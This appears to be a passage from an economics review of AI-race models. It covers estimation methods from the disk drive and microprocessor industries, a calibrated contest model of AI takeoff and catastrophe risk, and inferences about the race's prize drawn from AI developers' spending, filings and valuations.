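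Departures like these can change a company's apparent beliefs without anyone changing their mind. Suppose eight of a company's ten senior people put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and two put it at 50%. The average is 14%, but it falls to 5% if those two leave. An observer who saw the company become less cautious might think it had learned something reassuring.

The people with a say in a company also have different things to lose. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while founders and staff might lose their lives in a catastrophe. In the six-firm example, a firm expected to gain from AGI if its loss in a catastrophe was $100 billion, but expected to lose if it was $400 billion. The right figure for a real company depends on who controls it.

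When the members of a group contribute voluntarily, as in an alliance of states, each weighs only its own benefit, so the group's spending understates what winning is worth to all of them together. In the version of this model that Corchón presents, if the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, a group's total effort does not depend on how many members it has. An alliance of ten states would then spend no more than one member would alone, although all ten would share in the victory. Jia and colleagues cite experiments in which people put less effort into a contest as members of a group than as individuals. They advise researchers to study individual contestants where possible, but that is not possible for AI races.

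A single estimate of an organization's perceived risk, chosen to fit its past choices, may still help predict what it will do next, as long as the same people keep making decisions in the same way. It is a poor guide to how the organization would respond to new evidence about risk, because that depends on who hears the evidence and whether they can act on it. One check is to estimate perceived risk separately from two kinds of decision. If a company's spending implied a perceived risk of 2% and its release delays implied 20%, then either the model is wrong or different people are making the two decisions.

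## Estimated races in other fields and calibrated AI races

Economists have estimated the hidden costs and incentives of competing firms from their behavior in a few industries with long, detailed records. Their method, structural estimation, was to write down a game, assume that the firms played it as theory predicts, and search for the parameter values that best reproduced what the firms did. Modelers of the AI race have mostly used calibration instead, choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces a few target figures, some of which are assumptions.

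An estimated model can fail to fit the data because it has few parameters and many observations to match, but a calibrated model with one free parameter for each target will usually match every target exactly, even if it is wrong.

### Disk drives

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied how hard disk drive manufacturers switched from one generation of drives to the next between 1981 and 1998. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Established manufacturers moved to the smaller drives later than newcomers did, and many never moved. They had a reason to wait because new drives would take sales from their old ones ("cannibalization"), but moving early might discourage rivals ("preemption"). Switching might also have cost them more or less than it cost newcomers.

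An earlier version of the paper, Igami (2013), describes the data and the three-step estimation method. An annual trade publication listed the world's manufacturers, including firms that announced a drive but never shipped one, and recorded average prices and the number of drives sold. It provided 259 observations for this switch, each covering one firm in one year. Each year, a manufacturer of old drives could leave the industry, carry on or adopt the new drive, and a newcomer could enter or give up.

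1. From prices and sales, Igami estimated how buyers weighed price, size and storage capacity, and therefore how many old drives each new one would displace.
2. He inferred production costs by assuming that each firm chose its output to maximize profit. He could then calculate what a firm would earn in any year with any number of competitors.
3. Given those profits, he searched for the costs of adoption that made the firms' actual decisions most likely.

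By the third step, he already knew what each firm stood to gain and had to infer only the costs, whereas an analyst of the AI race has to infer the prize and every other parameter from the same set of choices.

In the model's units, adopting the new drive cost an established firm 1.99 and a newcomer 4.60, although the newcomer's figure includes the cost of entering the industry. High costs therefore do not explain why established firms were late. Cannibalization explains at least 57% of the gap between them and newcomers in the published version, and at least 51% in the earlier one. The timing of adoption shows the effect of preemption. In the fitted model, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% just before demand took off in the late 1980s, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and one more would have earned too little.

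Even with these records, Igami had to assume several things. He set the firms' discount rate himself, because data of this kind rarely identify it. He assumed that adoption costs fell by 6% a year, in line with production costs. Where the game had several equilibria, he used the first one his algorithm reached. He also assumed that firms foresaw demand perfectly and predicted their rivals' behavior correctly on average. The study therefore estimates the firms' costs but takes their beliefs as given, using the rational-expectations assumption that Manski considers implausible in most settings.

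He also knew how the race had ended. The old drives had all but disappeared by 1998, so he could solve the game backward from that year. Nobody can do this for a race to AGI that is still going on.

### Microprocessors

The rivalry between Intel and AMD looks more like the AI race. The two companies sold 95% of the processors in personal computers, and benchmark tests measured the quality of their products directly. Each could draw on the other's technology, so neither got too far ahead and the lead changed hands. Goettler and Gordon's *Does AMD spur Intel to innovate more?* (2011) uses quarterly data from 1993 to 2004, when processor performance doubled about every seven quarters.

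In their model, computer owners decide each quarter whether to upgrade, and the two companies set prices and research budgets. A larger budget makes an improvement more likely, and the company that is behind improves more easily. Goettler and Gordon chose the parameters so that averages from the simulated industry, such as prices and rates of innovation, matched the recorded averages.

Without AMD in the model, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster, because a monopolist whose customers already own its product has to keep improving it to sell them a replacement. Consumers would still have been about $12 billion a year worse off, because Intel would have charged more.

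That result depends heavily on specifying the game correctly. Even with twelve years of data on two firms, the effect of competition on innovation changed sign when Goettler and Gordon ignored that customers can keep their old processors and wait for better ones.

AI developers also release products often and sell them at known prices, so economists could probably estimate a similar model of the market for AI services. It would measure *b* in Han and colleagues' game, the prize that developers collect along the way, as Intel and AMD did every quarter. No developer has yet won the final prize *B*, which goes once to the first to reach AGI, or borne the cost of a catastrophe.

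Political scientists face a similar problem with international crises and deal with it by pooling many of them. Curtis Signorino developed a "strategic estimator" that fits a game to the recorded choices of states. Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz applied the same idea to crisis bargaining, in which one state decides whether to make a demand, its opponent decides whether to resist, and the first state then decides whether to fight or back down. How often crises end at each stage is evidence of what the states stood to gain or lose. The method requires treating crises between different states, sometimes decades apart, as plays of the same game. The record at least includes crises that ended in war, whereas no AI race has ended in the disaster that the models describe.

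### A contest over arrival dates

Gan provides the most detailed calibration of an AI race. He models a "takeoff", the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capabilities research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

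More research brings the end of the takeoff closer, with diminishing returns. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end from 18 months to about 22. The delay is short partly because computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a slower developer has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

If developer *i* arrives after *T*ᵢ months, its chance of winning the commercial prize is

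*p*ᵢ = exp(−*κT*ᵢ) / (exp(−*κT*₁) + … + exp(−*κT*_N)).

This is Emery-Xu and colleagues' logistic contest with arrival dates in place of capability and safety, and *κ* is its decisiveness. With Gan's value of *κ* = 0.075, a one-month lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55% of the time.

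Each developer has a business worth *B*, and the winner also receives a prize worth *Π*. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prize and all the businesses. With *N* developers, the prize is a share *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) of the industry's total potential gain. Gan assumes that this share is one half, so with three developers the prize is worth 3*B*.

Going more slowly is safer in the main calibration because it leaves more time for safety research. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*). He calls the reduction in *H* from one more month of delay the "value of a month", *V*. When all three developers put half their computing power into research, *V* is about 8.3% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all three delayed by a month, that probability would fall to about 73%.

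Now suppose that one of the three considers arriving a month later than the others.

1. It creates a third of the hazard, so its delay lowers the total by *V*/3. Its chance of surviving to collect anything rises by about that proportion.
2. Waiting a month costs it 0.25% of its payoff, because it discounts the future at 3% a year.
3. Its chance of winning falls by *κp*(1 − *p*) = 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 3*B*, that is a loss of 0.05*B*. Without a catastrophe it expects 2*B* in all, so the loss is 2.5% of its payoff.
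4. It has no reason to change its pace when *V*/3 equals 0.25% + 2.5%, which makes *V* 8.25%.

In general, with *N* developers and a monthly discount rate *r*, a symmetric equilibrium requires

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a rule makes all three developers arrive a month later, nobody's chance of winning falls, and together they get the full benefit of the lower hazard. Delay is then worthwhile as long as *V* exceeds *r*, which is 0.25% a month. Under the common rule that maximizes the developers' joint payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is 6% instead of 75%. Gan calls the gap between the two thresholds, 8.25% and 0.25%, the "racing wedge".

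### Where the targets come from

The 18 months and the 75% come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post that proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. One proposal is for outside assessors to estimate the risk each company is running and for the government to cap it. In the post's example of what a cap might look like, there are three companies, and a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Assessments and caps lower that chance to about 40%, an average of roughly 1% per company per month. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is, and offers the numbers only "for the sake of example".

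Gan uses all four figures but gives the 40% a different meaning. In the blog post, it is the risk under a system of assessments that might lead companies to monitor their models more closely or choose safer designs. In the model, it is the risk that remains after a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues. This figure determines how quickly safety research reduces danger, and therefore how much a month is worth.

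He also assumes that half of the hazard comes from having models in use and half from training stronger ones, and that three-quarters of the total hazard arises in the second half of the capability scale. He assumes the 50% research share too, rather than taking it from any developer's accounts. Together, these assumptions make *V* equal to 8.25% at the racing share.

The discount rate and the number of developers explain *Nr* = 0.75% of the 8.25%, so the contest must account for the other 7.5%. With three developers, *κπ* must therefore be 0.0375, and with a prize share of one half, decisiveness *κ* is 0.075.

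The 0.075 is how decisive the race would have to be for developers facing this particular danger to put half of their computing power into research. It is not an estimate of how much a month's lead is worth to Anthropic or OpenAI.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

As with *r* and *V* in the Tullock contest, *κ* and *π* appear in the equilibrium condition only as a product, so the research share cannot determine either one alone. The value of *κ* also depends on other assumptions, and the table gives the value that satisfies the condition when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same. The values for other prize shares and for a risk of 25% follow from Gan's formula, and the remaining values are Gan's own.

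| Assumption changed | Decisiveness (*κ*, per month) | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds against a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | × 2.5 |
| Prize is 25% of total value | 0.150 | × 6.0 |
| Prize is 75% of total value | 0.050 | × 1.8 |
| Developers put 25% of computing power into research | 0.061 | × 2.1 |
| Developers put 75% into research | 0.082 | × 2.7 |
| Takeoff takes 36 months at full speed | 0.096 | × 3.2 |
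| Full-speed risk is 25% | about 0.01 | × 1.1 |
| Takeoff takes less than about 13 months | No value fits | – |
| Full-speed risk is below about 11.8% | No value fits | – |

The research share, the one item in the table that an auditor could get from a developer's records, has little effect on *κ*. Tripling the share from 25% to 75% raises *κ* only from 0.061 to 0.082. Conversely, small changes in decisiveness produce large changes in behavior. Halving *κ* would lead developers to put 8% of their computing power into research, and doubling it would lead them to put in 95%, the most the model allows. Someone who already knew the technology and the danger could therefore estimate the product *κπ* quite tightly from a measured research share.

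The assumed danger matters far more. When Gan sets the full-speed risk at 25%, a group of forecasters' 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, the value of a month drops to 1.7% and decisiveness falls almost eightfold. The same research share could come from developers who think a catastrophe is likely and the race is decisive, or developers who think a catastrophe is less likely and a year's lead hardly matters.

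Observing how rivals respond when a developer slows down could help separate *κ* from *π*. Suppose that one of three evenly matched developers slows down slightly. According to Gan's formulas, its rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than 3*B*, and speed up if it is worth less. When a rival falls back, a developer can expect a larger payoff. If the prize is large, the developer then has enough to lose in a catastrophe that it becomes more careful. Rivals would slow down if the prize were 75% of the total value and speed up if it were 25%. At the assumed 50%, they would not react to a small slowdown. A researcher would need to see several such slowdowns, with nothing else changing at the same time.

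### Why some targets cannot be met

Risk has a lower limit because, at a given research share, the value of a month, *V*, is proportional to cumulative hazard. When the full-speed risk is 11.8%, *V* is 0.75% a month, which discounting and shared hazard fully explain without any contest. At a risk of 10%, *V* is 0.63%, and *κ* would have to be negative, meaning that arriving late would improve a developer's chances. Developers who perceive so little danger would put more than half of their computing power into research even if there were no prize for speed.

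That limit makes the model hard to apply to real companies, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. He argues that the risk in his model should be higher, since the model assumes a full-speed takeoff. But the difficulty also arises because the model leaves customer revenue out of a developer's payoff, so only fear of catastrophe stops the developer from putting everything into research. A real company also keeps some computing power out of research because customers pay for it. If lost revenue counted as a cost of research, a positive *κ* could fit a 50% share even at a low perceived risk.

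A short takeoff causes a different problem by making delay less valuable. In the model, delay gives safety research more time, which lowers the hazard, but it also prolongs the period in which dangerous models are in use, which raises it. With an 18-month takeoff, the extra research time adds 10.8% to the value of a month at the racing share, and the longer exposure subtracts 2.6%. If the takeoff lasts 9 months and still carries a 75% risk, each month is more dangerous. The research time then adds 11.0% and the exposure subtracts 6.4%, so the net value of a month falls to 4.6%.

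Putting 4.6% into the equilibrium condition still gives a *κ* of about 0.04, but at that point *V* falls as research increases, and the condition identifies the worst choice instead of the best. A developer whose rivals put 50% into research would do better by either almost stopping or racing at the 95% maximum. No value of *κ* makes 50% an equilibrium once the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months.

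Developers still compete in these cases, but the model no longer explains a research share of exactly one half. For example, if Gan keeps *κ* at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, developers race at the maximum. The fit also fails if the 12-month pause leaves a risk above about 49%, or if models already in use account for more than about 79% of the hazard.

### How much the contest explains

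The contest supplies 7.5 of the 8.0 percentage points in the racing wedge, or 94%. Gan points out that this figure largely reflects the fitting procedure rather than evidence about AI developers. He sets the contest's contribution equal to whatever discounting and shared hazard leave unexplained, so the 94% is (*V* − *Nr*)/(*V* − *r*). Choosing a different prize share and refitting *κ* cannot change it. Anything else that makes real developers hurry, such as national rivalry or impatient investors, would also be attributed to the contest. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the same formula gives 66%.

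He also calculates how much of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule is due to the contest. Removing the contest alone cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each developer already counted all of the hazard it creates, instead of a third, the risk would be 33% with the contest in place, and removing the contest would close only another 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed. The average of the 91% and 39% figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

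Only a conditional claim remains. If developers faced a danger as large as the one in the example, discounting and shared hazard alone could not explain why they put half of their computing power into research.

Data from outside AI could test more of the model's predictions. One is that research shares rise sharply with the number of developers, from 11% with two to 50% with three and 95% with four, if the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on that number. The number of competitors in the disk drive industry changed over many years, while the AI industry has only a short history so far.

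The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may offer another test. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, voluntarily committing to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because it does not limit research. If it led developers to raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, the model predicts that they would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and that the risk would fall only to 54%. Those shares add up to 100%, which would leave nothing for customers. A company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to do that, so this prediction probably results more from leaving revenue out of the model than from how developers race.

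### Two other ways of choosing numbers

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a narrower decision with better data. A developer with a model that is good at finding software flaws must decide when to release it and to whom. Defenders use the model to find a flaw and to write, test and ship a patch, then have to wait for users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backward from the patch. The chance of success at each step depends on how capable the player's model is.

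Attackers keep the advantage of their shorter path if everyone gets the model at once, but defenders who get it early can patch flaws while attackers are still using the previous generation. Landolt and colleagues find that early access for defenders is the best policy for both the defenders and the developer, whose payoff combines defenders' welfare with the cost of a later release. Mozilla has already had such access, and used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

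Software companies find and patch flaws all the time, so part of this model can be based on real vulnerability records. The capability estimates are a weaker input because they come from a panel of language models used in place of human experts, though Landolt and colleagues check that their conclusion holds across the range of answers. The game covers only the contest over software flaws and leaves out what a developer would gain by reaching AGI before another developer.

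Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model has hardly any measured inputs. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. The outcome depends on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and the harm from losing control of it. In the published examples, the winner's advantage is 1 or 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.1 or 0.2. Roussel and colleagues use these illustrative values to map what the states would do at each combination of capability gap and harm.

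The maps contain four regions. Both states pause in the first and race in the second. In the third, either joint restraint or a race can last, as in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

Even their 15% risk of catastrophe from racing is a number Roussel and colleagues chose from within the range of several survey results, not one taken directly from a survey. They cite median estimates of about 5% for human extinction, a finding that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad, and an older result of 31% for bad or extremely bad outcomes. They also cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. These may show which way the perceived cost is moving, but they do not give a value that would place the United States or China on the map.

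### Data that developers could publish

Developers have some of the missing numbers in their own records. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists data that companies could collect and feasibly share. The paper examines whether AI systems that help with AI research will make progress accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power. Several items on its list would also help researchers estimate race models.

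| Requested from developers | What outsiders know now | Use in a race model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing power for experiments, by field and over time | An estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs 10% | How much effort each developer puts into research |
| Spending on computing power to run AI systems that do research | Almost nothing | How quickly a lead might grow |
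| Research staff, by seniority and by type of work | Total headcount, which grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies | Effort, and what it costs |
| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Estimates of computing costs for a few companies | Growth in effort after allowing for cheaper chips |
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | How far extra effort brings arrival forward |

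Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, to see how well one can replace the other. They admit this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration relies on rough data, but unlike Gan's, it compares a threshold with separate evidence, so the result could have gone either way. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, which is below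 the threshold even using a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

Spending data could directly reveal how productive a company believes each research input to be. If a company gets the most research it can for its money, the share of its budget that goes to an input equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more of that input. If the company is mistaken about what makes research productive, its budget shares still reflect what it believes, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A developer that moved money from staff to computing power, with prices unchanged, would reveal that it had come to expect more from computing power.

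None of the requests covers how much computing power developers spend on safety, how likely they think a catastrophe is, or how much they value finishing first. With full publication, Gan could replace his assumed 50% research share with the actual figure, but he would still have to assume how dangerous developers think a takeoff is.

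## Spending, hiring and company valuations

Companies must disclose their accounts before selling shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, filed to sell shares in spring 2026, a few months after buying the AI developer xAI. Anthropic followed in October. Their filings let outsiders try to infer the prize from spending using real figures.

### What the developers have committed

Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. This is the latest total, from an amendment Anthropic filed on November 10, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

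OpenAI's figures are less firm. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had forecast $856 billion of spending on computing. The report also gave a projected cash deficit of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 76% of its total capital spending, according to *SpaceX S-1* by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

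These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because one is a contractual obligation, one is a private forecast and one is money already spent. A further difficulty is that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta report capital spending for the whole company, which combines AI research with cloud computing and advertising.

Anthropic's $70.7 billion is the best figure to put into the Tullock contest, in which an actor's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort. Suppose Anthropic is one of three identical actors and the whole sum is its effort. At *r* = 1, each spends 2/9 of the prize, so the prize is $318 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

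| Assumption changed | Implied prize |
|---|---|
| None | $318 billion |
| Decisiveness (*r*) is 1.5 | $212 billion |
| Decisiveness is 0.5 | $636 billion |
| Five actors instead of three | $442 billion |
| Actors see a 50% chance that a catastrophe destroys the prize | $636 billion |
| Half of the spending serves present customers | $159 billion |
| Three-quarters of the spending serves present customers | $80 billion |
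| Effort includes everything due before the end of 2030 | $2,032 billion |

Choosing the lowest option for every assumption gives a prize of $53 billion, and choosing the highest gives $11.3 trillion, more than 200 times as much. The $70.7 billion figure provides no basis for preferring either estimate.

The formula also assumes that Anthropic spends as much as it would like. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. Too little capacity would send customers to competitors, and too much could leave Anthropic with bills it cannot pay. He said the company therefore plans cautiously, around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth. If fear of insolvency limits its spending, the true prize is larger than the formula implies.

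A payment due next year also reflects what Anthropic believed when it signed the contract. Peterson cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, which put infrastructure obligations at $518 billion or more, with about 80% either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Most of those payments would stay the same even if Anthropic halved its estimate of the prize, so new commitments are better evidence of what it believes now.

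### Serving customers or racing

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice. Without that expense, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $4.4 billion.

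Whether the $5 billion counts as effort in the race depends on how the chips were used. Answering customers' requests is ordinary business, while training a stronger AI model is closer to what the race models mean by effort. But the same chips can do both, and a stronger AI model brings in customers as soon as it goes on sale. In Han and colleagues' terms, a dollar spent on research can earn some of the per-round benefit *b* as well as a chance at the final prize *B*.

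A developer could even sign very large compute contracts without thinking about AGI at all. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for its computing while its customers can leave at any time. A company in that position needs capacity just to keep the customers it has.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's purpose goes further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems improve AI systems, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If that reading is right, a good part of Anthropic's computing is for the race, although the share is unknown.

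Revenue also affects the weaker inference, which depends only on whether staying in the race is worth its cost. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion of it. Customers had paid for nearly all its other spending. If the race had cost investors only $10 billion, an actor with a one-in-three chance of winning would need a prize of at least $30 billion to justify it. If the cost were instead next year's full $70.7 billion, ignoring the revenue it brings in, the minimum would be $212 billion.

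### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Some of the money behind these commitments comes from the companies that receive it. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that notes from the chip company Broadcom cover $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets.

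An ordinary investor who puts $5 billion into a developer must expect to get it back from the developer's success, but a supplier can also get it back from sales to the developer. If Microsoft invested the full $5 billion in Anthropic and earned a 17% margin on $30 billion of Azure sales, it would recover its money even if its shares became worthless. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence than an ordinary investor's that it expects Anthropic to win a large prize.

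Adding up everyone's spending can also count the same dollars twice. If Anthropic uses Microsoft's $5 billion to pay for Azure, the money is counted once as Microsoft's investment and again as Anthropic's spending on computing. Stakes in AI companies also affect the suppliers' profits. Graylin (2026), a technology executive who thinks developers overrate the prize, says in the essay *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that gains on stakes in private AI companies made up nearly 60% of Alphabet's and Amazon's income in the first quarter of 2026.

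Rivals also trade with each other. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Futurum Group. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, nearly half of what SpaceX invested in AI in the first quarter of 2026. Treating all of SpaceX's AI spending as xAI's effort would overstate that effort, because it would include machines that a competitor uses.

The lease may be evidence that SpaceX did not expect an enormous prize to go to whoever was slightly ahead, since a developer that did would hesitate to rent computers to a rival. But SpaceX may have had more capacity than xAI could use, or have wanted steady revenue to show investors before its share sale.

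### What revenue would justify the valuations

Investors pay for future profits, so a developer's share price might be better evidence about the prize than its spending is. In a study published in October 2026, Peterson infers revenue from price, starting with the valuations in the latest completed funding rounds at the time, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March and $965 billion for Anthropic in May.

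The method is a reverse cash-flow calculation. If *P* is the price, *R*ₜ revenue in year *t*, *m*ₜ the share of revenue left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment, *d* the discount rate and *g* the growth rate after year ten, then

*P* = Σ *R*ₜ*m*ₜ/(1 + *d*)^*t* + *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*)/((*d* − *g*)(1 + *d*)^10),

where the sum runs over the first ten years. The last term is the value today of everything the company earns afterward.

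1. Peterson takes starting revenue from what the companies reported with those rounds, $24 billion a year for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic.
2. He assumes that revenue grows by the same percentage every year for ten years.
3. In his reference case, the cash margin rises in a straight line from −10% at the start to 25% in year ten. The discount rate is 15%, and cash flow grows by 2% a year after year ten.
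4. He then searches for the growth rate that makes the right-hand side equal the price.

To justify its price, OpenAI needs revenue to grow by 49% a year, reaching $1.32 trillion in year ten. At a 25% margin, that yields about $330 billion in cash that year. If that cash flow then grows by 2% a year, it is worth $2.59 trillion in year ten, or $641 billion today, which is three-quarters of the price. Cash from the first ten years accounts for the other quarter. Anthropic needs revenue growth of 41% a year, which brings its revenue to $1.47 trillion in year ten.

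Together the two companies need $2.79 trillion in year ten. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they need $733 billion, and annual growth of 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic is enough. The combined figures for other assumptions are:

| Change from the reference case | Combined revenue needed in year ten |
|---|---|
| None | $2.79 trillion |
| Discount rate of 10% | $1.21 trillion |
| Final margin of 40% | $1.68 trillion |
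| Both of these | $0.73 trillion |
| No growth after year ten | $3.16 trillion |
| Losses in each of the first five years | $3.07 trillion |
| Cash flows after year ten count for half | $4.56 trillion |
| The business itself is worth 75% of the announced price | $2.07 trillion |

In the reference case, OpenAI earns about $15 billion over the first five years. OpenAI's own forecast is reportedly a deficit of $278 billion. Using that deficit instead, spread evenly, raises the company's revenue requirement from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion.

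To judge whether such revenue is plausible, Peterson compares it with possible world spending on AI software and services in 2036. If that spending were $5 trillion, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it in the reference case and 15% in the favorable one. If it were $2 trillion, they would need 140% of it in the reference case. At the prices Peterson assumes, 200 million consumers and 100 million business users would bring OpenAI $53 billion a year in subscriptions, leaving at least $295 billion to come from customers who pay by usage.

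Developers might also earn money from advertising, royalties on drugs or stakes in businesses that use AI. Peterson finds signs of all three but few disclosed terms. In one collaboration, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo carried out, and production costs for a protein system fell by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, but it is unclear whether OpenAI receives a share. This matters for race models because a technology can be worth a great deal even if its developer receives little of that value.

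The price has risen since Peterson's study appeared. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026), and *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion at that price. With Peterson's method and his original starting revenue, Anthropic alone would now need about $2.3 trillion in the reference case or $0.6 trillion in the favorable one. Its revenue has grown since May, but doubling the starting figures lowers the reference requirements by only 2% to 3%.

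### Why a price is not a belief

The calculation shows what would have to happen for the price to be fair but, as Peterson says, not that anyone expects it to happen. Investors could agree to the same $852 billion valuation if they expect moderate revenue and accept a 10% return, or if they expect four times as much revenue and demand 15%. They could also have made no such forecast and hope to sell their shares at a higher price next year.

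Even if every investor had a careful forecast, a company's valuation would combine its probability of winning with the value of the prize. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that investors give OpenAI a one-in-three chance of winning the race.

- If the company would be worth nothing after losing, it must be worth $2,556 billion after winning, and the prize is $2,556 billion.
- If it would still be worth $700 billion after losing, it must be worth $1,156 billion after winning, and the prize is $456 billion.

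Both cases give an average of $852 billion. In the second, most of the price reflects an ordinary software business that does well wherever AGI comes from. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell the two cases apart.

Investors in private funding rounds often buy preferred shares, which carry protections that other shares lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate a company's value. This is partly why Peterson also tries a target of 75%. Anthropic's public sale largely avoided this problem by offering common shares, but its price reflected the views of the people who bought, since investors who thought it too high could stay away. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes".

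Those investors do not run the company either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company owned by the seven founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no right to profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic may spend more than the prize to its investors would justify if its managers would pay to keep a less careful developer from winning, or less if they put safety ahead of profit.

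### The market in SpaceX's filing

SpaceX estimated its total addressable market at $28.5 trillion in a draft of its filing, according to Reuters (Wang and Seetharaman, April 2026). This is the most revenue a company could earn if it captured every customer. Fortune reported a month later that AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the estimate, including $22.7 trillion for business software applications. The estimate excludes China and Russia.

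Graylin thinks the business figure can only be explained by wages. The world spends $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and information technology, so the rest must come from AI doing office work, for which employers now pay about $30 trillion. He says many heads of AI companies privately expect the first company to reach AGI to collect about that much. If he is right, they perceive an enormous prize. But his evidence is private conversations, and he is arguing against the belief he describes. He thinks most of the gain will go to cheaper models and the businesses that use AI.

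In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1, SpaceX warns investors against giving its market data "undue weight". It says that some of the data rest on management's own estimates and that statements about market size are "inherently uncertain and imprecise". It also refers readers to a risk factor on the possibility that its estimates of future markets prove wrong.

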